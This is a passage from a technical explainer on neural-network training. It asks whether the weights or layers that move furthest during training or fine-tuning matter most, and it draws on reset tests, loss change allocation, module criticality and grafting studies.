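How far each weight moves also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into steps. At the start of the two-weight example, the gradient is $-10$ for $a$ and $-0.01$ for $b$. Plain gradient descent moves each weight by its gradient times the learning rate, in the direction that lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step takes $a$ all the way to 0.1 and moves $b$ by 0.0001. After 1,000 steps, $b$ reaches about 0.095. Raising the learning rate can't speed up $b$ much, because above 0.02 each step in $a$ overshoots by more than the last.

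If training stopped after those 1,000 steps, the loss would be about 0.004 and $a$ would still have moved slightly further than $b$, so ranking the weights by movement would correctly put $a$ first. The ranking is wrong only if training continues until $b$ also reaches its target value.

Adam, whose variant AdamW is a standard optimiser for language models, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. On the first step these have the same magnitude, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves the same distance. With a learning rate of 0.01, both $a$ and $b$ move to 0.01, although one gradient is 1,000 times the other. Weight $b$ then keeps moving long after $a$ has reached its final value. The distance a weight moves under Adam therefore depends more on how consistently the gradients pushed it in one direction than on how large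 they were. Retention experiments do give different results for models fine-tuned with SGD (gradient descent on random batches of examples) and with AdamW.

### Different weights, same function

Some changes to the weights have no effect because different weights can compute the same function. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling its input therefore doubles its output, and halving the weights that lead out of the unit cancels the change. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) uses this to show that a ReLU network has infinitely many equivalent settings, because multiplying one layer by any positive $\alpha$ and dividing the next by $\alpha$ leaves every output the same.

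Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, lists similar pairs in transformers. Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix changes no prediction. By relative distance, the query matrix would have moved by 100% and the key matrix by 50%. The value and output matrices form another such pair. The two matrices of an MLP block also do if the block uses ReLU units, but not if it uses the smoother GELU units found in some models.

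Normalisation layers rescale their input to a standard size, so multiplying the weights just before them by a constant has no effect, even if no other layer compensates. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) writes this as $L(cW) = L(W)$, but calls it a strong idealisation. In a whole transformer, enlarging a layer's matrices changes how much the layer adds to the residual stream. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives this as one reason transformers are not fully scale invariant. The scales of the embeddings and output layer also matter.

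Training can produce this kind of movement by itself. If the scale of $W$ has no effect on the loss, the gradient $G$ has no component along $W$, and a plain gradient step is at right angles to it:

$$\|W - \eta G\|_F^2 = \|W\|_F^2 + \eta^2\|G\|_F^2.$$

Every step therefore makes $W$ larger, although its size doesn't affect the output. The size does affect how much later steps change the direction of $W$, since the same step turns a large matrix less than a small one. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) describes the size as acting only through an effective learning rate.

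A change that leaves the model's behaviour intact can therefore still affect what the model learns next. Kim illustrates this with a model whose output is the product $ab$ and whose loss is $(ab)^2/2$. The settings $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both give an output of 1. After one Adam step of 0.01, the outputs are $0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 0.980$ and $9.99 \times 0.09 \approx 0.899$. Kim also rescaled matrix pairs in a saved checkpoint of a language model with 124 million parameters and resumed training. The loss barely changed at the restart, but the final perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, was 3.78 points worse than without the rescaling. Plain gradient descent has a similar problem. In an unbalanced ReLU network, it can make the small weights grow very large while the large ones hardly move, according to *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep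 Learning* (2017).

The weights can change even more freely if the outputs only have to stay the same on a particular dataset. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) searched for directions in which they could move a trained network's weights without changing its outputs on the data. In a small ReLU network, they could typically move the weights about 300 times further in these directions than in ordinary ones before the outputs changed noticeably.

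Many of these directions exist because a ReLU unit outputs zero on part of the data. Its incoming weights can change in ways that alter its input sum only on those examples, and its output doesn't change as long as the unit stays off. Late in training, ineffective directions made up 16–64% of all possible directions of change within the second and third hidden layers of networks trained on handwritten digits. These figures don't measure how much training moves the weights in those directions. The outputs also stay fixed only on the chosen data, so the same movement could matter on other inputs.

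### Updates that work only together

The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian describe how pairs of weights interact. If training changed two components $C$ and $D$ by $\Delta_C$ and $\Delta_D$, the estimated increase in loss from reverting both is the sum of the increases from reverting each alone, plus $\Delta_C^\top H_{CD}\,\Delta_D$. This extra term is zero in the example with $a$ and $b$, but it can be large in a network.

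A large change to one weight can have little effect unless another weight changes too. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights $u$ and $v$, the correct output is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1 - uv)^2$. Training raises both weights from 0.1 to 1, which reduces the loss from 0.490 to zero. Reverting either weight lowers the output to 0.1 and raises the loss to 0.405. This undoes 83% of the improvement, so the model needs both updates. Keeping only one update also gives an output of 0.1, so one update alone achieves only 17% of the improvement.

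The same example shows that the quadratic formula can be very inaccurate for large changes in the weights. Applied at the trained weights, it predicts that reverting both $u$ and $v$ will raise the loss by $0.405 + 0.405 + 0.81 = 1.62$, but the actual increase is 0.490.

LoRA is an extreme case. Resetting the matrix $B$ to its starting value of zero removes the adapter's effect, however much $A$ changed in training.

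Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured how much such interactions contribute in their digit networks. They shifted every layer's weights in random directions by 1% of the weights' overall size, then split the change in output into three parts: the first-order effect, the effect of interactions between layers, and the effect of nonlinear activation functions such as ReLU. Throughout training, the interactions contributed more than the activation functions did. The damage to performance from reverting layers one at a time may therefore not add up to the damage from reverting them together.

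### Crediting movement along the training path

Comparing only the first and last weights ignores what each movement did to the loss when it happened. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, which stands for loss change allocation, instead give every weight credit at every training step:

$$A_{t,i} = g_i(\theta_t)\,\big(\theta_{t+1,i} - \theta_{t,i}\big),$$

where $g_i$ is the slope of the loss on the whole training set with respect to weight $i$. Adding up these credits over training shows how much of the total change in loss came from each weight. A negative total means that the weight's movement helped to lower the loss, and a positive total means that it hurt. A weight that moves while its slope is zero gets no credit, however far it goes.

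In the first example, $a$ gets a credit of $-0.5$ and $b$ gets $-0.005$ over the whole path, which match in size the increases in loss from reverting them. But in the second example, $u$ and $v$ get $-0.245$ each, although reverting either raises the loss by 0.405. Credit divides the total improvement among the updates, so it doesn't measure how much of that improvement would remain without one of them.

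The formula also needs a correction, because slopes change during a step. When gradient descent takes $a$ from 0 to 0.1 in one step, gradient times movement gives a fall of $10 \times 0.1 = 1.0$, twice the true fall of 0.5. Lan and colleagues average the slopes at the start, middle and end of the step with weights 1, 4 and 1. Here the average is $(10 + 4 \cdot 5 + 0)/6 = 5$, which gives the correct fall of 0.5. When they trained the image network ResNet-20, the uncorrected method overestimated the total fall in loss by about 1,190%, while the corrected method was off by 0.03%.

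Much of the weight movement in these networks didn't help. On an average step, only 50–58% of the weights that had any effect moved in a direction that lowered the loss. Most weights switched between helping and hurting, so there was no stable group of useful weights. In ResNet-20, a weight reversed direction about once every seven steps on average.

Changes to whole layers could also raise the loss. In ten runs of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, changes to the first and last layers consistently raised the loss overall, while changes to the other layers lowered it. When Lan and colleagues kept the last layer fixed at its random initial weights, the network reached a lower training loss. The network still needs a last layer to give an answer, but it did better without the changes that training normally makes there. Fixing the first layer did not improve the training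 loss, because the neighbouring layers then lowered it less.

Lan and colleagues' explanation is that the last layer lags behind the others. SGD with the usual momentum setting averages past gradients, so the information it uses is about nine steps old. They gave only the last layer fresher gradients. As they shortened the delay, that layer went steadily from hurting to helping, and its neighbours began to hurt instead. The credit a layer gets therefore depends on its timing relative to other layers. In two small networks trained on handwritten digits, however, every layer helped.

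Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, had already used gradient times movement to stop networks from forgetting old tasks while they learn new ones. They keep a running total $\omega_k$ of how much each weight has lowered the loss, then divide it by the squared distance $\Delta_k$ that the weight moved:

$$\Omega_k = \frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2 + \xi}.$$

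The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. Training on the next task then penalizes changes to weights with a high $\Omega_k$. When Zenke and colleagues trained a network on five pairs of digits in turn, its accuracy on the first two pairs fell to chance without the penalty but dropped only slightly with it.

Ignoring $\xi$, the score is $0.5/0.1^2 = 50$ for $a$ and $0.005/1^2 = 0.005$ for $b$, which is half of each weight's curvature. If two weights lowered the loss by the same amount, the one that moved further gets the lower score, because each unit of its movement lowered the loss by less.

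Zenke and colleagues use the small-batch gradients that training already computes. This adds little computation but tends to overestimate each weight's contribution. Lan and colleagues recompute the gradient on the entire training set, which is far slower but keeps the total of the contributions accurate.

### Do later layers change more only because they take larger steps?

When researchers fine-tune a language model, its later layers usually change more than its early ones. The later layers are closer to the output, where the error signal enters, so they might change more only because they receive larger updates. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) tested this in 240 training runs on 15 models, comparing each model's activations before and after fine-tuning at seven depths and fitting a line to the amount of change. The slope was positive, meaning that later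 layers changed more, in 189 of 190 ordinary runs.

In further runs, Billa rescaled the update after every training step, without changing its direction, so that each layer moved by exactly 0.1% of the size of its weights. If larger steps fully explained the slope, it should disappear in these runs.

| Model | Word prediction: ordinary | Word prediction: equal steps | SimCSE: ordinary | SimCSE: equal steps |
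|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125M | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |

On word prediction, the slope remained in the first three models, where each layer's MLP block works on the output of attention. It shrank or disappeared in CodeGen and Pythia, where attention and the MLP block run in parallel on the same input. Larger models did not show this pattern. With equal steps, the slope was larger in Pythia-1.4B (0.265) than in OPT-1.3B (0.099).

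On SimCSE, which trains a model to represent whole sentences, the slope vanished or reversed in every model except BERT. Billa's explanation is that the early layers of the other models receive almost no gradient from the task, so scaling up their tiny steps mostly amplifies noise.

Larger steps therefore explain the pattern in only some cases. Even where the slope remains, it doesn't show that later layers learn more, because their inputs have already passed through the earlier layers and small changes can accumulate with depth. Layers that take equal steps can also differ in total movement, since steps can cancel out in one layer and add up in another.

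Billa measured how much layers changed rather than whether the model needed them, but also tried using the results to choose where to put LoRA adapters. In BERT, adapters in the layers that had changed most did worse than adapters in random layers on two of three tasks. In Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention, they did better than adapters in random layers on all three. Putting adapters in every layer usually worked best, as Asiaee also found on grade-school math.

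### Large weights that serve no purpose

A weight's final size can also be misleading. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer. They multiplied its matrices together to get "virtual weights", which measure how one unit directly affects another, such as how an input token (a word or piece of a word) affects the score of a possible next token.

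After the token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest of these direct connections pushes the model towards predicting "utions". "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It usually does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights. They arise because the model represents 4,096 tokens as vectors with only 256 dimensions. The tokens have to share those dimensions, so the model can't set every connection independently.

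To find the connections that matter, the researchers estimated how much each one affects the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.38. Removing the smallest connections instead raised it far more. For one unit that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest connections were among the most helpful.

Even when a connection has a real effect, another connection can cancel it. For example, one unit that responds to line breaks receives strong signals about a token's position in the text through two routes. These signals add up to a nearly constant value, so the large position weights on either route are little help in predicting when the unit becomes active.

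These results concern the size of connections after training, not how far any weight moved. A virtual weight is also a product of several matrices, so researchers can't revert it by resetting one parameter. But when training strengthens one connection, it probably also changes others that use the same dimensions, whether or not those changes are useful.

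## In models trained from scratch, do the parts that moved furthest matter most?

The parts that moved furthest sometimes matter most, but distance moved is an unreliable guide. When training starts from random weights, resetting a layer to its initial weights removes everything that layer learned from the data. If the network still works, it didn't need what training changed in that layer, however large the change. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on image networks in 2019 and compared the results with how far each layer had moved. Other researchers have since applied similar tests to robot controllers, speech recognisers and transformers.

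### Which layers tolerate a reset

In the MNIST network with three hidden layers, only the first was sensitive to a reset. Neither the typical change in a layer's weights nor the largest single change obviously tracked its sensitivity. The sharp drop in sensitivity after the first layer counts against a simple explanation that Zhang and his co-authors considered, that gradients grow as they pass backwards through the network and so give the first layer the largest updates. If that were the cause, sensitivity should decline gradually from layer to layer.

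Networks with more spare capacity had fewer critical layers, so the same layer could be critical in a narrow network and ambient in a wide one. When the researchers made the layers wider, resetting the layers above the first did less harm. Widening helped less on CIFAR10, which is harder than MNIST but has about as many training images. They interpret this to mean that in a wide network on an easy task, training the first layer is enough, and the others can stay close to random transformations.

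VGG networks are plain stacks of convolutional layers, which apply small filters across an image, followed by a few fully connected layers. On CIFAR10, they had more critical layers than the small network, but the pattern was similar, with critical layers near the input and ambient ones near the output.

In ResNets, the critical layers were spread through the network. A ResNet consists of several stages, each containing several blocks. Most blocks add their output to an unchanged copy of their input, so information can bypass them. The first block of a stage has to transform the copy too, because its output has a different shape from its input. Zhang and his co-authors suggest treating each stage as a small network with its critical layers near the start. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, many of the blocks that copy their input unchanged were also critical, especially in smaller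 ResNets.

The bypass probably also explains why ambient ResNet blocks tolerated both fresh random weights and their own initial ones. The final layer of a ResNet, which has no bypass, tolerated its initial weights but not fresh ones, as did the upper layers of the MNIST network.

In these larger networks, whether the more important layers had moved further depended on how movement was measured. In VGG16, the layers near the output were ambient but contained some of the largest single changes. Their typical change was smaller than that of the critical layers, so ranking layers by typical change roughly matched their importance. In ResNet50, the critical layers had moved slightly further than the others.

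Many ambient layers had barely moved. Zhang and colleagues emphasise this in the 2022 version of their paper, where they call such layers "robust" instead of ambient. The evidence against using movement as a guide comes from layers that changed as much as the critical ones and still tolerated a reset, not from layers that tolerated a reset after hardly changing.

The researchers trained most of these networks without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and without batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. When they used both, the link between movement and importance became less clear. For many layers of ResNet50, resetting the layer to its weights after one pass through the data hurt performance more than resetting it to its initial weights. On CIFAR10, some layers were further from their starting point after the first pass than at the end of training, so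 the distance between their first and last weights understates how much they moved during training.

### Resetting, freezing and removing several layers

All these tests changed one layer at a time. Zhang and colleagues also reset several layers together. An MNIST network with five hidden layers still worked after they reset any one layer above the first, but it failed when they reset all of those layers at once. When they reset all but the first block of each stage in ResNets, ResNet18 held up fairly well but deeper networks failed. Resetting alternate layers worked much better, and networks could tolerate resetting up to about half their layers if those layers were chosen well. A layer is therefore ambient only while enough of the others keep their trained weights.

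*What Survives the Reset* (2026) offers a possible reason why first layers are so often critical. It starts from a language model that has already had one round of training and so has an advantage over a randomly initialised model in the next round. Replacing its first layer with random weights removes 70% of that advantage, but copying only the trained first layer into a randomly initialised model provides just 14% of it. Also copying six attention heads from later layers, which together find and continue repeated text, raises this to 79%. Without the first layer, the six heads provide only 15%. The later heads depend on what the first layer adds to the residual stream, so damage to that layer also disables them.

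Zhang and his co-authors next tested whether the ordinary blocks in ResNets needed training. They trained some networks with every block except the first of each stage frozen at its random initial weights, and others without those blocks. The table shows the error rates, in percent, of both kinds of network, of fully trained networks, and of fully trained networks with one block reset.

| Dataset | Network | Fully trained | One block reset (average) | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
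|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet50 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet101 | 8.53 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet152 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 32.78 | 33.84 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet | ResNet152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

The reset column tests whether a finished network needs what training changed in a single block. The frozen column tests whether training has to change those blocks when the rest of the network can adapt to them. The removed column tests whether the network needs the blocks. The values in this last column are the same for all three depths because the three networks are identical without the extra blocks.

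For ResNet50 on CIFAR10, removing the blocks raised the error by only 0.83 percentage points, while freezing them at random values raised it by 3.34. On ImageNet, ResNet50 also did better without the blocks than with random ones. But the two deeper networks did more than 5 points better with random blocks than with none, so even untrained blocks were useful in those networks.

The reset and frozen columns are not directly comparable, since one involves a single block and the other many. In a closer comparison, resetting a group of blocks after training did much more damage than freezing the same group during training. The other layers can adapt to frozen blocks as they train, but in a finished network they have already adapted to the trained blocks and can't readjust after a reset.

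### When the layer matters but its training doesn't

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, applied the reset test to networks that control two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco. The robots had to reach a target using a camera image and, in some versions, the positions and speeds of their joints. Each network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, a recurrent layer that carries information over time, and an output layer. Some networks trained with fixed visuals, and others with colours and textures that changed at every step, a technique called domain randomisation.

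In nearly all the networks, resetting the recurrent layer to its initial weights did little harm, although those weights had changed noticeably. This might mean that the robots didn't need a memory. To test this, Dai and his co-authors fixed the recurrent layer's state at its average value, which stopped it from carrying information forward.

| Robot | Training visuals | Joint information | Success normally | Success with fixed state |
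|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Fixed | No | 100% | 99% |
| Fetch | Fixed | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| Fetch | Randomised | No | 98% | 66% |
| Fetch | Randomised | Yes | 100% | 84% |
| Jaco | Fixed | No | 100% | 92% |
| Jaco | Fixed | Yes | 100% | 94% |
| Jaco | Randomised | No | 65% | 42% |
| Jaco | Randomised | Yes | 99% | 75% |

The networks trained with randomised visuals used the recurrent layer, but most of them didn't need the changes training had made to it, presumably because random recurrent weights already retained enough information for the output layer to use. The comparison is slightly loose because the researchers reset only the best network in each condition but averaged the second test over all of them. Still, it shows that a layer isn't necessarily safe to delete just because the network still works after that layer is reset.

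### Measuring how much of a change is needed

*The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2019) tested points along the whole path from the initial weights to the trained ones, whereas a full reset tests only the two ends. Its modules are single convolutional or linear layers, smaller than the ResNet blocks in Zhang's experiments. In ResNet18, one convolution in the second stage was critical, while resetting most other modules had little effect. The pattern was similar with a different initialisation method and with Adam instead of SGD.

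Movement again failed to pick out the critical modules. This time the researchers measured it by the operator norm, which is the most that the change in a module's weights can stretch an input. They then moved each module part of the way back towards its initial weights,

$$\theta_i(\alpha) = \theta_i^{0} + \alpha\,\big(\theta_i^{F} - \theta_i^{0}\big),$$

while every other module kept its trained weights. The superscripts $0$ and $F$ mark the weights of module $i$ before and after training. At $\alpha = 1$ the module is fully trained, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is fully reset. They also added random noise of size $\sigma$ to see how precise the weights needed to be. The criticality of a module is

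$$\mu_i = \min_{\alpha,\,\sigma}\; \frac{\alpha^2\,\|\theta_i^F - \theta_i^0\|_F^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where the minimum covers only those values of $\alpha$ and $\sigma$, both between 0 and 1, that keep the average training error below a chosen limit.

Suppose two modules both moved a distance of 10 in training. The first still works when moved 90% of the way back to its initial weights ($\alpha = 0.1$) with noise of size 0.1 added, so its criticality is at most $(0.1 \times 10 / 0.1)^2 = 100$. The second can be moved only 20% of the way back ($\alpha = 0.8$) and tolerates noise of only 0.02. If no other combination of $\alpha$ and noise gives a lower value, its criticality is $(0.8 \times 10 / 0.02)^2 = 160{,}000$. Criticality therefore depends on how much of the distance the network needs and on how sensitive the loss is to noise along the way.

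Chatterji and colleagues added up the criticality of all the modules in a network and used the total to predict how much worse the network would do on new images than on its training images. Across nine networks trained on CIFAR10, total criticality had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the actual gap, compared with 0.38 for total squared movement. On CIFAR100, which has more categories, the figures were 0.55 and 0.33. These results support criticality as a way to compare whole networks, but they don't test how well it ranks the modules within one.

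Which modules are critical also depends on how training starts. *What is being transferred in transfer learning* reports that when a network starts from pretrained weights, layers nearer the output have narrower valleys, meaning they tolerate less disturbance along the path.

### Later tests on speech, wrong labels and memory

*Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (Zhou, Guliani and colleagues, 2021) found some agreement between how much a layer changed and how much the model needed it. The study reset one layer at a time in Conformers, speech recognition models that combine attention with convolution. In the largest model, the attention weights changed more in the later layers, and those layers were also more likely to be critical. The convolution weights didn't show this pattern. For attention, it was weaker in the medium-sized model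 and absent in the smallest. Larger models also had more ambient layers, and the same layers tended to be ambient in all five training runs.

Zhou and colleagues used these reset test results to choose which layers to train less, saving computation when they adapted a speech model to new recordings. Randomly dropping half the units in the four most ambient layers during this training gave a word error rate of 6.6%, compared with 7.3% when they did the same to the four most critical layers.

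Training examples can strongly influence a layer's weights, but that doesn't show that the layer stores them. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of their training images random wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. These images contributed about as much to the size of the gradient as all the correctly labelled ones together, and mostly pulled the weights in the opposite direction. This happened to a similar degree throughout the network.

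The researchers then reset one layer of a small ResNet and retrained that layer alone on correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network went back to giving the memorised wrong labels nearly 100% of the time, although the retraining had left out those images, so the other layers must have retained the information. When the researchers searched for individual neurons instead, they could often change a memorised answer by removing about five neurons scattered over several layers, a group too small for a test of whole layers to detect.

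Retraining after a reset can also distinguish components that store information from those that help retrieve it. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, trained a transformer with 25 million parameters to memorise random sequences and to search through graphs step by step. Removing all the MLP blocks, or one type of attention matrix throughout the model, destroyed both abilities, so removal couldn't show which part was more important for which task. They instead reset one type of component to new initial weights, retrained the whole model, and measured how quickly each ability returned.

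The model relearned graph search fastest after the researchers reset its MLP blocks, more slowly after they reset the value and output matrices, and slowest after they reset the query and key matrices, so most of the procedure seems to be in attention. For the random sequences, they retrained the model on 10% of the data and tested it on the rest, which it couldn't relearn without seeing it again. Those tests indicated that the MLP blocks store most of the sequences, while attention helps the model retrieve them. The study didn't rank components by how far they moved, but it shows why failure after a reset can't establish that a component holds the lost information.

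### Equal movement, unequal importance

*When Does Synthetic Relational Data Teach Models to Use Relations?* (Dubey, Bouadi and colleagues, 2026) compares movement and importance within a single type of attention. It examines four copies of a transformer that fills in missing values in databases. The copies started from the same random weights, but each trained on artificial databases from a different generator. One set of eight attention heads collects information from linked rows, such as all the orders that belong to a customer. Silencing the whole set raised the loss by 0.127, from 0.241, in the copy trained on data from a generator called RelDiff, but changed it by at most 0.003 in the other three.

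The researchers then removed the eight heads one at a time. In the RelDiff copy, removing head 0 raised the loss by about 0.032, which was 39.5% of the total increase from the heads whose removal raised it. If the heads had been equally important, each would have accounted for 12.5%.

The weight changes, unlike the effects of ablation, were spread almost evenly across the heads. Dubey and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every head changes by the same amount and approaches 1 as the change becomes concentrated in one head. It was between 0.016 and 0.020 in all four copies. With eight heads, a coefficient of 0.020 means that no head can account for more than 14.5% of the total change. The increases in loss from the ablations have a coefficient of at least 0.27. Head 0 may still have changed slightly more than the others, since the coefficient doesn't show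 which head changed most, but the differences were far too small to show how much more it mattered.

At a coarser level, the weights were some guide. Of the model's three kinds of attention, the RelDiff copy differed most per weight from the average of the four copies in the kind that collects linked rows. But another copy differed from the average even more in a different kind of attention that also connects tables, and scrambling the links between tables raised that copy's loss by only 5.3%, about as much as in an untrained model. Dubey and colleagues trained only one model on each generator's data, so they can't tell whether another run would also concentrate so much of the effect in one head.

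## Which weight changes from fine-tuning carry the new behaviour?

In some models, a tiny share of the weight changes carries almost all of the new behaviour, but picking the weights that changed most does not reliably find that share. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already works, so researchers can undo millions of individual weight changes and still have a model worth testing. They either keep only a chosen set of changes (retention) or undo only a chosen set (reversion).

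The published results seem to conflict. In one study, selecting the weights that changed most works poorly. In another, undoing the changes to those weights improves the model, and in a third, those changes account for most of what the model gained. The studies kept or undid changes to very different numbers of weights and measured the size of a change differently, which probably explains much of the conflict.

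### How grafting finds a small set of weights

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) looked for a very small set of weight updates that would give a pretrained model its new skill. Their method, grafting, copies the fine-tuned values of a few weights into the pretrained model and leaves the rest unchanged. This is retention with a mask $m$ that is 1 for the copied weights and 0 for the rest. They mainly used RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million weights, and fine-tuned it separately on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another.

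There are far too many possible masks to try them all, so the algorithm starts from a guess and improves it.

1. Rank all the weights by how far they moved, $|\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0|$, and put the top 0.001% into a starting mask $m_{\text{base}}$.
2. Give every weight an adjustable number $S_i$ and define the mask as
$$m = m_{\text{base}} \odot (1 - \sigma(S)) + (1 - m_{\text{base}}) \odot \sigma(S),$$
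where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Set every $S_i$ so low that $\sigma(S_i)$ is almost 0, which makes $m$ equal to the starting mask. Raising $S_i$ now takes a weight out of the mask if it was in, and puts it in if it was out.
4. Run 100 steps of gradient descent on $S$ to lower the grafted model's loss on the task. The pretrained and fine-tuned values themselves never change.

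The chain rule shows why this search can do better than a ranking by movement. If $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight $i$ in the current grafted model, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i} = g_i\,(\theta_{\text{ft},i} - \theta_{0,i}).$$

The search therefore favours weights whose slope times movement is strongly negative, much as loss change allocation does. In the earlier example, this product at the pretrained weights is $-10 \times 0.1 = -1$ for $a$ and $-0.01 \times 1 = -0.01$ for $b$, so the search would add $a$ first, although $b$ moved ten times further. The slopes also depend on which weights are already in the mask, so the search can partly account for updates that work together.

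### What a graft of 0.01% can do

The final masks contained fewer than 8,500 weights, at most 0.01% of the total. With the larger of two training sets, the grafted models reached at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task. Their average accuracy was 91.3% on tasks with a single sentence, compared with 92.0% for the fine-tuned models, and 80.9% on tasks with two, compared with 84.3%. With the smaller training set, they reached only 93–94% of the fine-tuned accuracy on three tasks. GPT-2 needed a larger share of its weights, about 0.05%.

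A graft that keeps 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy may keep a smaller share of the improvement from fine-tuning. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy was 88.0% after fine-tuning and 84.7% after grafting. There are two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. If the pretrained model did no better than that, the graft kept 34.7 of the 38 points gained, or 91%.

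When Panigrahi and colleagues skipped the search and kept only the most-moved weights, accuracy was much lower, and the gap was widest for the smallest sets. The most-moved weights were still a good starting point for the search, since many of them also appeared in the final mask. But at this size, a list of the most-moved weights leaves out too many other useful ones.

BitFit, an existing method, trains only a model's biases and reaches 87.8% on QNLI. But when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model and then kept only the changes to its biases, it performed poorly. Training the biases alone can teach a model the task, but ordinary fine-tuning stores most of the skill in other weights. The researchers also tested grafts with the weights outside the mask set to zero instead of to their pretrained values. These failed even when the mask kept 90% of the weights, so a graft only works as a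 small correction to a complete pretrained model.

Discarding the other 99.99% of the updates improved the models in some ways. Fine-tuned models were often too sure of wrong answers. On QNLI, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 10.2 percentage points after fine-tuning to 1.0 after grafting. The grafted QNLI model also did about 5 points better on two related datasets that it hadn't trained on. Some of the discarded updates had apparently fitted the model to details of its training data.

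### Sparse grafts and the optimiser

These results come from models fine-tuned with SGD. When Panigrahi and colleagues used AdamW instead, small grafts performed much worse on both tasks they tried. AdamW's steps depend little on the size of the gradient, so it spreads movement across many weights. If every weight had moved equally far, a mask covering 0.01% of the weights would contain only 0.01% of the movement, whichever weights the search chose.

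Sparse grafts worked again once the researchers added a penalty on movement to the training loss,

$$L(\theta) + 0.001 \sum_i |\theta_i - \theta_{0,i}|.$$

Under this penalty, moving a weight lowers the total loss only if the move reduces the task loss by more than 0.001 per unit of distance. Training therefore leaves many weights unchanged and concentrates the change in those that reduce the task loss most.

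The optimiser can't be the whole explanation, because a model that learned eight tasks at once with AdamW contained small task-specific grafts, without any penalty. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that having to do well on several tasks pushes a model to keep the skills for each task separate. In a version trained on the same eight tasks with SGD, they started each search from an empty mask, so how much each weight had changed didn't guide the search. The searches still found a small set of weights for each task, and these sets overlapped very little. Each graft helped mainly with its own task and a few similar ones.

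Since AdamW is a standard choice for language models, the 0.01% figure describes one way of fine-tuning them, not fine-tuning in general.

### Undoing the changes that look largest

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, ran the opposite test on larger models by restoring the most-changed weights to their pretrained values. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B with AdamW to answer factual questions, such as where a person was born, without looking anything up. Before training, they sorted the training facts into five groups by how often the pretrained model completed each one correctly.

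They ranked weights by relative change,

$$r_i = \frac{|\theta_{\text{ft},i} - \theta_{0,i}|}{|\theta_{0,i}|},$$

and restored those with the highest $r_i$ first. The table gives accuracy (in percent) on new questions about the same topics, after training on 1,920 examples.

| How often the model already knew the training facts | Nothing restored | 10% of weights restored | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
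| Never | 45.0 | 52.1 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 1.5 |
| Up to 25% of the time | 52.4 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 22.1 | 1.1 |
| 25–50% | 58.8 | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 1.6 |
| 50–75% | 57.7 | 60.0 | 58.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Over 75% | 55.2 | 58.2 | 58.7 | 56.5 | 0.6 |

Restoring 20% of the weights improved all five models by 1.2 to 9.9 points. The largest gain in the table, 10.5 points, came from restoring 40% of the weights in the model trained on unfamiliar facts. In four of the five models, restoring 20% also raised accuracy on the training questions, so the removed changes weren't helping those models fit their training data.

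Part of the gain came from repairing damage. A model trained on 240 unfamiliar facts scored 55.3%, while one trained on 1,920 scored 45.0%. Restoring weights raised the second model's score to 55.4%. In the group of facts known 25–50% of the time, however, the restored model scored 62.2%, better than any version trained on 240 examples. The benefit was smaller on other tasks. With 10% of weights restored, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 57.7% to 59.6%, and scores for summarising news articles hardly changed.

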